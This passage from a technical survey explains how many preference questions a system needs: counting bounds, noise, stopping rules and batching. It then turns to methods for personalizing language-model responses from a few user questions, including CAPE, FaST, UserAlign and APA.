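Comparisons were clearly less tiring physically, but the study found no clear difference in other kinds of effort. Before giving their ratings, one group in each condition answered 20 comparisons, while the other gave six demonstrations after some practice. A single comparison may therefore be much easier than a single demonstration, even if the two sessions felt similar overall. Fitzgerald and colleagues assumed that a demonstration takes twice as much effort as a comparison. These ratings can't test that ratio,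 because participants rated whole sessions rather than single answers.

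## How many questions are needed and when to stop

Some limits on what a system can learn from K answers hold for every query strategy, because they follow from counting the possible answers.

### The counting limit

Suppose every question has two possible answers and the user never makes a mistake. K questions can then produce at most 2^K different sequences of answers. The system makes one estimate for each sequence, so it can make at most 2^K different estimates, however it chooses its questions.

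With weights of length 1 and no prior knowledge, the true weights could be any point on a sphere. Each estimate lies within an angle θ of only a small round patch of this sphere, called a cap. To guarantee an error of at most θ for every user, the system needs enough estimates for their caps to cover the whole sphere:

2^K ≥ 1 / (share of the sphere in one cap)

With 8 weights, a cap with a radius of 0.1 radian (5.7 degrees) covers about one part in 69 million of the sphere. Locating the weights this precisely takes about 26 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 69 million), and therefore at least 26 answers. Twenty answers allow at most 1,048,576 estimates, whose caps can cover the sphere only if their radius is at least 10.4 degrees, so 20 answers can't guarantee an accuracy better than about 10 degrees. If users' weights are spread evenly over the sphere, the estimate after 20 answers can be within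 0.1 radian of the true weights for at most 1.5% of users.

| Number of weights | Bits needed for 0.1 radian | Smallest error anyone could guarantee after 10 answers | After 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.2° | less than 0.001° |
| 4 | 12 | 10° | 0.9° |
| 8 | 26 | 29° | 10° |
| 16 | 53 | 46° | 27° |
| 32 | 107 | 59° | 44° |

Each additional weight adds about 3.4 bits to the information needed. Halving the permitted error adds about one bit for every weight except one. At one bit per answer, that means about seven more answers with 8 weights and 31 more with 32.

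Real systems need more answers than this because caps overlap and few questions split the remaining candidates exactly in half. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, cite a guarantee that, when answers are error-free, a system that always asks the question that rules out the most candidates needs on average at most ln(n) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible strategy. Here n is the number of equally likely candidates. For 1,000 candidates, the factor is 7.9.

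A system can also work with fewer than 26 answers. A ranking of four trajectories carries up to 4.6 bits, so six rankings could be enough in principle. A starting belief learned from other users reduces the number of bits needed, because it makes some directions unlikely.

The system may not need precise weights. To pick the best of 1,000 trajectories, it needs at most 10 bits of information. Golovin and colleagues give an extreme example with n equally likely candidates, where each question checks a single candidate and the system only needs to know whether the last one is correct. One question about the last candidate is enough, but a strategy that tries to rule out as many candidates as possible may check them in order, which takes about n/2 questions on average, or 500 for 1,000 candidates.

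### How noise raises the number

Real answers carry less than one bit each. With β = 1, the answer to the delivery robot's question about A and B provided 0.25 bits. At that rate, 26 bits would take 104 answers. Ten answers would provide 2.5 bits, enough to distinguish between five or six equally likely candidates.

Even this illustration is optimistic, because answers become less informative as the candidates get closer together. The robot gained 0.25 bits when its candidates ranged over 90 degrees. Suppose only two candidates remain, 0.1 radian apart, on either side of a tie between A and B. The reward gap is 0.14 for one and −0.14 for the other, so the user would pick A with probability 0.535 if the first is correct and 0.465 if the second is. One answer provides about 0.004 bits, and the robot would need hundreds of answers to tell the two candidates apart.

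Repeating a question doesn't help if the user makes the same mistake every time, which *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) describes as persistent noise. The system then has to find a different question that tests the same weights.

### A simulation that needed hundreds of questions

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, studied a harder version of the problem that arises with assistive devices such as exoskeletons, which are wearable frames that help people move. The device controls its own settings, but the user cares about outcomes, such as how much energy walking takes, and each person's body responds differently to the same settings. The system therefore learns a forward model, which predicts the outcomes of each setting, together with an inverse model, which estimates the user's reward for those outcomes.

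For each question, the user tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one. Park and Collins allow two minutes for this. They simulated 30 users with eight control settings, eight outcomes and nonlinear rewards, and counted the questions each strategy needed before the inverse model predicted 90% of held-out comparisons correctly.

| Query strategy | Questions to reach 10% error | Time at two minutes each |
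|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Mutual information (another name for information gain) | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

These numbers depend heavily on which pairs are in the test. Park and Collins scaled each user's rewards to run from about 0 to 1, and included many held-out pairs with reward gaps as small as 0.02. At that gap, a simulated user picks the lower-reward option 24% of the time. When the test included only pairs with a gap of at least 0.08, Boundary Lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 questions. Most of the 413 questions therefore improved predictions about choices that matter little to the user.

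With a linear reward and comparisons in random directions, an estimate that is off by 18 degrees gets 10% of comparisons wrong. The counting limit implies that guaranteeing this accuracy with 8 weights takes at least 15 noiseless answers. Park and Collins' system needed far more because the answers were noisy, the rewards were nonlinear, the outcomes were uncertain and the test had many near-ties. In their simulations, a linear reward model's error levelled off above 10%.

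### How Boundary Lookahead works

Information gain scores a comparison by what its own answer would reveal about the reward. Boundary Lookahead scores it by how much it would reduce uncertainty about a whole group of other comparisons:

1. Sample several thousand possible settings and predict their outcomes.
2. Select 32 targets. These are settings that would make informative comparisons with the previous one and whose outcomes the system could predict better after more trials.
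3. Draw up a shortlist of up to 24 settings to try next. It includes the most promising ones, some with very uncertain outcomes and a few random ones.
4. For each setting on the shortlist, consider both answers the user might give, and update the two models as if the trial had happened.
5. Calculate how much information comparisons with the 32 targets would still provide after each update.
6. Try the setting that is expected to reduce this remaining information the most.

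If U is the average information still available from the targets, the score is

score = U now − [P(new preferred) × U after that answer + P(old preferred) × U after that answer]

A large fall in U means that the trial has already given the system much of what it could have learned from the targets. Park and Collins measure the fall on the targets because a trial always reduces uncertainty about the setting the user has just tried, even if it reveals little about any other. To save time, the calculation in step 4 assumes that each trial produces its predicted outcome. Choosing a question takes 1.15 seconds, compared with 0.78 seconds for information gain.

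Information gain needed fewer questions than random selection when there were few outcomes, but more in the highest dimension tested. Park and Collins suggest that it favored parts of the outcome space where the system had little data. The sampled reward functions extrapolate differently there and disagree strongly, so a question about such a region looks informative. The answer may settle that disagreement without improving predictions elsewhere, and there are more of these regions in higher dimensions. Information gain also produced a less accurate forward model than random questions did, so users may not have experienced the outcomes it planned to ask about. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

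Park and Collins also found that adding irrelevant outcomes to the model increased the error modestly, while leaving out relevant ones increased it sharply. A designer who can ask only a few questions therefore has a reason to keep the list of outcomes short, but not by dropping any that users plausibly care about.

After 1,000 questions, Boundary Lookahead and information gain produced about equally good final settings when every setting was available. Boundary Lookahead did better when the researchers restricted half the control settings to particular ranges to test whether the system can use what it has learned on a different device. All the users were simulated. A real person would need 100 minutes to answer even the 50 questions for clearer comparisons.

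### Stopping when the next question costs too much

*Asking Easy Questions* assigns each question Q a cost c(Q), measured in bits, and calculates

r = max over Q of [information gain(Q) − c(Q)]

The robot asks the best question if r is zero or more, and stops if r is negative. The paper gives a proof that this rule is optimal. If r is negative, every available question costs more than it is worth now. The total information from a list of further questions is the sum of what each adds to the ones before it. Because of diminishing returns, each adds no more on average than it would if the robot asked it now, so the whole list also costs more than it is worth. If r isn't negative, asking the best question and then stopping is at least as good as stopping immediately.

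The proof, like the guarantee for greedy selection, covers only lists of questions fixed in advance, but a robot can wait for an answer before deciding whether to ask again. In the earlier case, the delivery robot assigns 90% probability to the weights (1, 0) and 10% to (0, 1). Suppose each question counts as a loss of 0.20 bits. The robot can ask about A and B, and then about another pair with the same features.

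| Plan | Expected information (bits) | Expected cost (bits) | Net (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask one question | 0.185 | 0.200 | −0.015 |
| Ask two questions whatever the first answer is | 0.303 | 0.400 | −0.097 |
| Ask a second question only if the first answer is B | 0.277 | 0.239 | +0.038 |

Under the rule, the robot stops because no single question is worth its cost. But the last plan is better than stopping, because the surprising answer, B, makes the next question worth more than twice its cost. The rule is therefore not optimal when the robot can adapt.

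Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* that choosing adaptive questions greedily by information gain may not come within any constant factor of the best strategy. A proof that it does would require returns to diminish after every possible answer, and information gain doesn't meet that condition.

Continuing when r is zero or more is always justified, but the rule can stop too early, especially when the robot is confident in its estimate and a surprising answer would change it. Checking two questions ahead before stopping would catch cases like this one.

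*Asking Easy Questions* tested the rule in its four simulated tasks. One version gave every question the same cost, ε. The other made questions cheaper if the two trajectories differed mainly in one feature:

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

To set ε, the researchers simulated 100 users and found the point in each interview where the alignment score had stayed within a range of 0.02 for three questions in a row. They calculated the ε that would have stopped each interview at that point, averaged these values, and tested the average on 100 new users. In every task, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

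This shows that a cost tuned on some simulated users works for others like them. The cost, ε, may not reflect the time or patience a question takes from a person, because the researchers derived it from the learning curve. They also needed the true weights to calculate alignment. In the user studies, they asked a fixed number of questions, so they didn't test the stopping rule.

Bits are also an awkward basis for deciding when to stop. Suppose only the weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) remain. The middle route is best for both, but asking about A and B would still provide 0.03 bits, so a robot that continues whenever a question provides more than 0.01 bits would ask it. Chajewska and colleagues' rule would end the interview at once because it depends on expected loss.

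Zhao and Jun want to order every pair in a dataset correctly, so they need a much stricter stopping condition. They have to assume that no pair is exactly tied, because no number of labels could establish which of two equal responses is better.

### Counting questions, minutes or effort

With a fixed budget of K questions, the system has no reason to stop early if another question might help. If each question instead carries a penalty, the length of the interview depends on the answers, so a user whose preferences are easy to learn finishes sooner. The designer can combine the two by stopping after K questions or when another question is no longer worth the penalty, whichever comes first.

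What the budget counts also affects which questions are best. Suppose a comparison takes 15 seconds, one unit of effort and provides 0.25 bits, while a ranking takes 40 seconds, five units of effort and provides 0.8 bits. Ignoring diminishing returns, the totals would be:

| Budget | Comparisons only | Rankings only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 2.5 bits | 8.0 bits |
| 5 minutes | 5.0 bits | 5.6 bits |
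| 20 units of effort | 5.0 bits | 3.2 bits |

Rankings are clearly better than other question types when the limit is the number of questions, but worse when the limit is the user's effort. A budget of ten questions is therefore meaningful only if the questions are about equally demanding. Time is easier to measure than effort, and it should include any wait while the system chooses the next question.

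### Asking questions in batches

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduced this waiting time by choosing ten questions at once. Their system samples 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance and computes their feature differences. For each batch, it finds the 200 pairs with the highest scores for volume removal, then picks ten of them in one of four ways:

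- **Greedy selection** takes the ten highest scores, which often belong to nearly identical questions.
- **Medoid selection** sorts the 200 pairs into ten clusters and takes the most central pair of each.
- **Boundary medoid selection** does the same, but uses only pairs on the outer edge of the 200, which are farther apart.
- **Successive elimination** repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the one with the lower score, until ten remain.

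The table compares the average computing time per question for successive elimination and for choosing questions one at a time.

| Task | One at a time (seconds) | Batches of ten (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tossing | 149.3 | 3.9 |

If a user takes 15 seconds to answer each driving question, a half-hour session has room for 19 questions chosen one at a time or 87 chosen in batches. This comparison overstates the effect of batching because the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space of trajectories, while the batch methods used the stored sample. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this, but argue that choosing questions one at a time from the sample would still be slower than batching. Park and Collins' system chooses each question in about a second, so waiting time is now a weaker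 reason for using batches.

The disadvantage of batches is that an answer can't influence the other questions in the same batch. In a simulated linear system, choosing questions one at a time took fewer answers to reach a given alignment than any batch method. Of the four batch methods, successive elimination came closest and greedy selection did worst, though still better than random questions. In Lunar Lander and the tossing task, the one-at-a-time method did poorly, probably because its continuous search got stuck on weak questions.

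Bıyık and Sadigh prove that greedy selection and successive elimination remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if they can ask b ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. To guarantee 90% of the best strategy's volume, the system needs 23 times as many questions in batches of ten, or 2.3 times as many if it chooses them one at a time. The bound for batches is loose because the proof assumes that only one question in each batch removes any volume.

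Choosing each question based on earlier answers helps most when there are few features. Each noiseless comparison divides the sphere of possible weights with a flat boundary through its centre. With two features, the sphere is a circle, and ten comparisons fixed in advance cut it into at most 20 arcs, while ten adaptive ones could distinguish up to 1,024 groups of users. With eight features, ten fixed comparisons can distinguish up to 1,004 groups, almost as many as ten adaptive ones.

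If the budget is ten questions and all ten are asked in one batch, no question can be adapted to earlier answers. Bıyık and Sadigh also started with a random batch, so their system would have used up this budget before choosing any question actively. They suggest starting with small batches and increasing the size, because early questions are the most informative. In their user study, ten people answered 150 questions in each of two tasks, and about 70 questions were enough for sensible driving.

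*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects pairs of trajectories until asking about them would add enough information, by a measure of volume, and then selects the most informative pairs as the next batch of questions. Several people can answer a batch in parallel. With a single user, batching saves no answering time and only reduces the computation between questions.

### How a known K should change the last question

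When the number of questions, K, is fixed in advance, the answer to the last one cannot help the system choose later questions. The system should therefore choose the last question by value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve its decision, even if another question would provide more bits about the reward weights. If no answer could change the decision, the system should skip the question and act.

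With two questions left, the system should choose the first by considering how much the second could then improve the decision. Working backwards, it finds the best last question for every possible first question and answer, then averages the resulting rewards over the answers to each first question. This lets it find pairs such as "B or C" and "fast or careful", which improve the decision only when both are asked. With 30 available questions and two answers to each, it must evaluate 30 × 2 × 30 = 1,800 combinations, which is easy, but with 500,000 questions it would have to evaluate 500 billion.

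*Preference Construction* (2025) plans over a known number of rounds, T, by treating the interview as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. The state is the set of answers so far, each action is a comparison, and the reward is how much the answer reduces uncertainty. Monte Carlo tree search makes the planning manageable by exploring only a sample of possible futures. But these rewards add up to the total reduction in uncertainty, so the method still chooses its last question by how much it reveals about the user's preferences. To make the best use of a known K, the planner should instead count only the expected reward of the trajectory the system finally carries out.

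## Users of language models: few questions and knowledge of other people

An explanation of how to treat lower back pain that suits a physical therapist may be useless to a patient with no medical background, and vice versa. A language model with no data on the user can ask a few questions before it answers. In this version of the problem, responses replace trajectories, the features are scores for qualities such as brevity, humour or technical depth, and the reward is still w·Φ.

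Humour has no obvious unit of measurement, unlike a robot's distance from a laptop. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) therefore use language models to define and score such qualities. They had GPT-4o read all the questions and possible responses and propose 20 qualities, so the designer doesn't have to write the list by hand. A small language model then scores each response from 1 to 5 on each quality. This model often gives some probability to several scores, so they average the scores, weighted by probability. For example, a 40% probability of a 3 and a 60% probability of a 4 give a feature value of 3.6.

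### Direction and importance

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, separate two hidden quantities. One is the direction a user prefers on an attribute, such as more or less jargon. The other is the attribute's importance, a number from 0 to 1, and the importances of all relevant attributes add up to 1. A grader gives each response up to 5 points for how well it matches the preferred direction on each attribute, and

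PrefAlign = sum of (importance × grade)

PrefAlign scores a response, so despite its name it serves as the reward, not the alignment score. Suppose Eva and Finn both want plain language and empathy. The importance of each is 0.7 and 0.3 for Eva, and 0.2 and 0.8 for Finn.

| Response | Grade for plain language | Grade for empathy | PrefAlign for Eva | PrefAlign for Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain but cold | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
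| Warm but full of jargon | 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

Eva and Finn both say yes when the assistant asks whether they like plain language and whether they like empathy, so it can't tell them apart by their answers. It can tell them apart with one question that asks them to choose between the two responses, because with β = 1 Eva picks the plain one 83% of the time and Finn picks it 8% of the time. Direct questions are good for learning whether a user likes or dislikes a quality, while comparisons show how the user trades one quality against another.

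In a linear reward, the sign of a weight gives the direction of the preference and its size gives the importance. Keeping direction and importance separate also allows a target in the middle, such as a moderate amount of jargon, which a linear reward can express only with an extra feature.

Both quantities can change with the task. Li and colleagues describe a user who wants precise medical terms while studying for an exam but plain language during her own emergency. An assistant may therefore have to start again even with a user it has served for months.

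Most attributes don't matter to most users. In the experiments in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), the system could ask about 15 attributes per task, but the average user cared about only two to four. If a user cares about three, five questions about randomly chosen attributes find one of them on average, miss all three 26% of the time, and find all three only 2% of the time. To do better with five questions, the assistant has to infer attributes it hasn't asked about.

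### Shared reward functions

People's preferences are often correlated. If people who want technical depth usually also want worked examples, a user's answer about one is evidence about the other. A low-rank reward model, also known as reward factorization, uses these correlations in two stages. First, the system collects comparisons from many people and finds the small set of shared reward functions, and each person's weights on them, that best predict everyone's answers. It then keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only a short weight vector for each new user.

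With 1,000 users and 100 qualities, fitting a separate linear model for each user requires 100,000 weights. With two shared functions, there are 200 weights inside the functions and two for each user, or 2,200 in total.

For example, suppose the data from other people produced these two functions:

F₁ = 0.8 × depth + 0.6 × worked examples

F₂ = 0.6 × brevity + 0.8 × warmth

A new user's reward is a₁F₁ + a₂F₂, so the system has to learn two numbers instead of four. By the counting limit, finding two weights to within 0.1 radian takes at least 5 noiseless answers, compared with 12 for four weights. The assistant has three possible responses:

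| Response | Brevity | Depth | Worked examples | Warmth | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: technical, with examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B: short and friendly | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| C: very technical, no examples | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

Suppose (a₁, a₂) is equally likely to be any of the delivery robot's four weight vectors, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The assistant asks the user to compare A with B, and the user picks A. The update is the same as the robot's first one, so the mean moves to (0.80, 0.40). The estimated weights on the original qualities are then 0.64 for depth, 0.48 for worked examples, 0.24 for brevity and 0.32 for warmth.

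The user's answer alone couldn't show whether they picked A for its depth or its examples. The system divides the credit between the two according to F₁, which came from other people.

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, classify *LoRe* (2025) as a method of this general kind. *LoRe* trains a preference model in advance on many people's comparisons, learns a new user's weights from that user's own comparisons, and uses the weights to guide the language model as it writes. It doesn't actively choose which questions to ask. A system could combine a low-rank model, which reduces how much there is to learn, with a strategy for choosing the next question.

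### Predicting the answers to questions nobody asked

CAPE, the method of Bose and colleagues, combines population knowledge with active questioning:

1. Collect complete preference profiles from many earlier users.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts a user's rating of each attribute from their ratings of others.
3. Ask a new user to rate one attribute from 1 (strongly avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer), or to say they have no preference.
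4. Update the predictions for all the other attributes.
5. Choose the next attribute by information gain or by how uncertain its predicted rating is, and repeat until five questions have been asked.
6. Give the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the response.

In one example, the first question is about conversational tone. A user who answers 5 gets a question about humour next, and a user who answers 1 gets one about formal definitions.

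The researchers tested CAPE on problems in medicine (MedQA), mathematics (AIME), social reasoning (SocialIQA) and common sense (CSQA). Each set had 100 problems with 50 simulated users per problem, and the researchers reserved 20% of the problems for testing. The simulated users answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. GPT-4.1 wrote and graded the final responses. In the table, a generic response scores 0 and a response written with the user's full profile scores 100.

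| Method | Questions | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to ask good questions | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| CollabLLM, trained for general interaction | 5 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average profile of the population | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

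Bose and colleagues emphasize CAPE's lead over reinforcement learning, an average score of 80.8 against 68.5. Comparing CAPE with the population average, which scores 75.5 without asking any questions, is more informative. Most of CAPE's score therefore comes from knowing what people usually want for this kind of task, and its five questions add about five points.

Choosing the questions well adds even less. After five questions, CAPE had closed 24% of the gap between the population average and a fully informed response, compared with 21% for the same model with random questions. Active selection saved about one question. Without the correlations between attributes, the score stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions the system asked.

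The reinforcement learning system was trained on the same profiles, but only through a single score at the end of each conversation, which doesn't show which question helped. It learned nearly fixed scripts of questions. In mathematics, it never changed its next question in response to an answer, while CAPE did so 39% of the time.

These results depend on the correlations being real. Language models wrote the simulated users' profiles, so a correlation between liking detail and liking worked examples may partly reflect stereotypes in the language models. CAPE would exploit such a stereotype as successfully as a true pattern. The researchers also split the data by problem rather than by user, so the experiment tests new tasks more directly than new kinds of people.

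### Sharing only the list of features

FaST uses a more limited kind of shared knowledge. Every user answers the same questionnaire, picking their favourite among three or four responses to each question. FaST then finds the 20 weights that make that user's choices most probable under the usual choice model for n options. It doesn't use other users' answers to form a starting belief, and it doesn't choose which questions to ask.

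Thonet and colleagues created two datasets. In DnD, ten fantasy characters choose how to act in game situations. In ELIP, eight users choose between explanations, and each user prefers a different combination of simple or expert, brief or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. GPT-4o simulated the choices of all 18 users. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a user's choice on new questions, after training on 64 answers per character in DnD and 50 per user in ELIP. All the methods used the same small language model, Phi-4-Mini.

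| Method | DnD | ELIP |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Language model that reads the earlier answers and describes the user first | 43.7% | 37.5% |
| Language model fully retrained as a reward model | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| Earlier feature-based method, with the same 20 features | 66.5% | 72.8% |
| FaST | 69.4% | 75.3% |

The retrained reward model predicted at least 96% of its training answers correctly, so it had largely memorized them. FaST had only 20 weights to fit, so it could memorize less. It took 7 seconds on an ordinary processor to learn the preferences of all eight ELIP users, while the reward model took 50 minutes on a specialized chip.

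Fifty answers is still five times a budget of ten. FaST kept its accuracy on ELIP with as few as 16 answers, but ELIP has only eight users, and three noiseless yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify one of them. Real people are unlikely to fall into eight types, so 16 answers may not be enough for them.

The learned weights can also improve new text. The system generates several responses, ranks them by the user's estimated reward, trains the language model on the best ones, and repeats. A language model used as a judge chose the trained model's responses over the untrained model's 77% of the time.

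### Finding one good response

UserAlign, the method of Pădurean and colleagues, needs neither data from other users nor named qualities. It generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images for a single request and looks for the one the user likes best. Its features are the numbers a standard pretrained model uses to represent each response, 64 for a text and 512 for an image.

In each question, UserAlign asks the user to choose between two responses. The first is the best response under the current estimate of the user's weights. The second is the response that could beat the first by the largest margin under any weights that fit the user's earlier answers. UserAlign then discards all weights that contradict the user's choice, and it can stop once no remaining weights would make another response much better than the current best. This method is close to the worst-case regret approach of Wang and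 Boutilier.

Ten answers can't determine 64 weights, but UserAlign only needs to pick one of 20 texts, which takes 4.3 bits of information. It also saves questions by assuming that the user never makes a mistake, so a single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weights. If the answers contradict each other, UserAlign uses the weights that fit them best. A version that allowed for mistakes had better theoretical guarantees but needed many more comparisons.

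After tests with simulated users, the researchers recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Some played a role described in a short profile, and others followed their own taste. At the end, participants compared the chosen response with the language model's default response. The table shows how often they preferred the chosen one. Random and active questions differ only in how the pairs are chosen.

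| Task | Comparisons | Random response, no questions | Random questions | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, role | 5 | 44.2% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Food advice, role | 10 | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Food advice, own taste | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food advice, own taste | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Image, role | 10 | 46.9% | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Image, role | 20 | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
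| Image, own taste | 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Image, own taste | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Even five random comparisons by real people produced a response that most of them preferred to the default, which is encouraging. Active selection helped clearly when participants played a role, but less when they followed their own taste. For images, the advantage of 1.5 to 3.2 points is smaller than the standard errors of about 3.6 points. Someone playing "a fan of retro games" has a simple rule to apply, while personal taste may be less consistent or harder to express with these features.

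Pădurean and colleagues treat each request separately, so a user who asks for dinner advice again the next day would have to answer questions again.

### Asking in words

To compare two long responses, a user has to read a lot, and the choice provides at most one bit of information. A direct question is quicker to read, and its answer can settle a specific matter. If the user replies "I avoid spicy food", the assistant doesn't have to infer this from a series of choices between restaurants. But the assistant has to think of the right question, and the user has to be able to describe the preference. Comparisons are safer when people recognize what they like but can't describe it, as with images.

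*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models ask such questions unaided. In one task, a simulated user with one to three hidden preferences asked for advice. The assistant could ask up to ten questions, one at a time, and gave a new recommendation after each answer. It succeeded if another language model judged that a recommendation satisfied all the preferences.

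With three hidden preferences, all the assistants succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care but only 20% to 50% on shopping. One example shows why the order of questions matters. A user who avoided spicy food wanted restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then fine or casual dining, then dietary restrictions, and found the preference with its third question. Qwen2.5-7B narrowed its questions too soon, asking about cuisine, regions of India, local dishes and festivals before it got to dietary restrictions.

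The assistants also had trouble using the preferences they discovered. Their most common errors were to neglect a preference later in the conversation or to apply it only partly in the recommendation. The success rates are inflated, because the judge ended the conversation as soon as a recommendation was good enough, a signal that a real assistant doesn't get. On the other hand, the four assistants were small models that were already dated in 2025.

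In a summarization task, the researchers also let the simulated user comment on a draft instead of answering the question. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patents rose from 64% to 100%. Such corrections in words let users raise points the assistant did not ask about. Tsaknakis and colleagues consider this degree of involvement unrealistic for most users. But an assistant can easily show a draft, and even an occasional comment could replace several questions.

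Li and colleagues tested 21 larger models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, on ten sets of problems with simulated users. The models could ask up to five questions but asked about 1.5 on average. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29%), the personalized responses suited the users worse than generic ones. The best combination closed only 40% of the gap between a generic response and one written with the user's full profile.

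More questions generally went with better responses (r = 0.445), but forcing the models to ask more improved results on social reasoning and worsened them on mathematics and science. The models solved 65.2% of problems correctly without personalization, 61.8% when they had to personalize with the full profile, and 60.1% when they had to discover the profile themselves. So even a perfect set of questions would not remove the whole loss in accuracy. Stronger models have appeared since this study, and they may both ask and adapt better.

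### When one answer serves many tasks

So far the value of an answer has come from a single decision, but an assistant that books travel, meals and meetings for the same person can use an answer many times. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seat preference. Asking about it takes the user time and effort, counted as a loss of 0.15, and knowing it improves each flight booking by 0.05. An assistant that considers only the current booking never asks, because asking appears to be a net loss of 0.10. Over four bookings the answer is worth 0.20, so asking once leaves the user 0.05 better off.

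In general, the value of asking about a preference is

value = (sum of the expected gains over future tasks) − cost of asking − cost of disclosing the answer

If every relevant task gains the same amount, the question is worth asking when the expected number of relevant tasks exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the gain per task, here 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.

The researchers' method, APA (Active Preference Acquisition), uses sample tasks to estimate the gain from asking a question. For each type of task, it calculates how much the answer would improve the assistant's choice, averaged over the answers the user might give. A language model estimates how often each type of task will come up. APA then asks the questions with the highest value relative to the burden of asking them, within a limit for each interaction.

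They tested it on 180 synthetic users, each with 27 attributes, about half of which were hidden. Net utility is the total quality of the assistant's choices over ten tasks, minus penalties for asking questions.

| Strategy | Questions per user | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 4.918 |
| Ask what a language model considers most worth knowing | 11.3 | 5.631 |
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.289 |
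| Ask if the answer pays off in the current task | – | 6.664 |
| APA | 3.7 | 6.755 |

Letting a language model choose its own questions gave worse results than asking none, because 74% of its questions had no effect on any task. APA's lead over the current-task rule was small and not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.0615).

As predicted, APA's advantage was larger for users who had preferences worth asking about only because the answers could be reused in later tasks. Over 20 tasks, these made up 34% of the preferences that were worth asking about and fit within the budget. APA asked about 80% of them, and the current-task rule asked about 5%. Among the 120 users with at least one such preference, APA's net utility was higher by 0.263 (p = 0.021).

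Asking about more of these preferences isn't always better, though. A strategy given all the answers and future tasks in advance asked about only 45% of the preferences and did better than APA. It also never asked before the first task that used the answer. An assistant can therefore wait until a preference becomes relevant, as long as it considers later uses of the answer when deciding whether to ask.

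The calculation assumes that the user's answer stays valid. A seat preference probably stays valid, but the preference for medical jargon in the earlier example does not. For a preference like that, the assistant should count only future tasks in the same kind of situation.

### Users who differ from everyone else

A system that has learned from other people can ask a new user fewer questions, because most users resemble someone it has already learned from. It can misjudge users who don't. This problem is worse if the system gives unusual preferences zero probability rather than a low one, because the user's answers then can't correct the mistake.

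Suppose one user in 50 has the opposite preference to everyone else, and users answer a question about it correctly 88% of the time. One unusual answer raises the probability that this user is the exception from 2% to 13%, and a second independent one raises it to just over 50%. The system can therefore correct its belief about the user with a few questions, but only if it asks them. With this starting belief, the first question offers just 0.04 bits of information, compared with 0.47 if both preferences were equally common. A system that picks questions by information gain will probably ask about something else, and the unusual user will have no chance to correct it.

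A low-rank model may be unable to represent some users. In the earlier example, suppose a user likes depth (0.6) but dislikes worked examples (−0.8). This user's weights are at right angles to both shared functions, so no combination of F₁ and F₂ approximates them. The best response for them is C, worth 1.2. Between A (−1.0) and B (0), they will probably pick B, and the assistant then concludes that they want short, friendly answers. If the next question offers A and C and the user picks C, the model can fit the choice only by lowering a₁, since F₁ is higher for A. This makes the estimate worse, because it also lowers the estimated reward of C.

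There is little published evidence on users with unusual preferences. Bose and colleagues removed attributes that fewer than three users cared about, so their test excluded some of the most unusual preferences. Their main results are averages over all users, and a method can raise the average while serving a minority worse. They warn that relying on inferred preferences can harm users whose needs differ, and recommend letting users correct those inferences.

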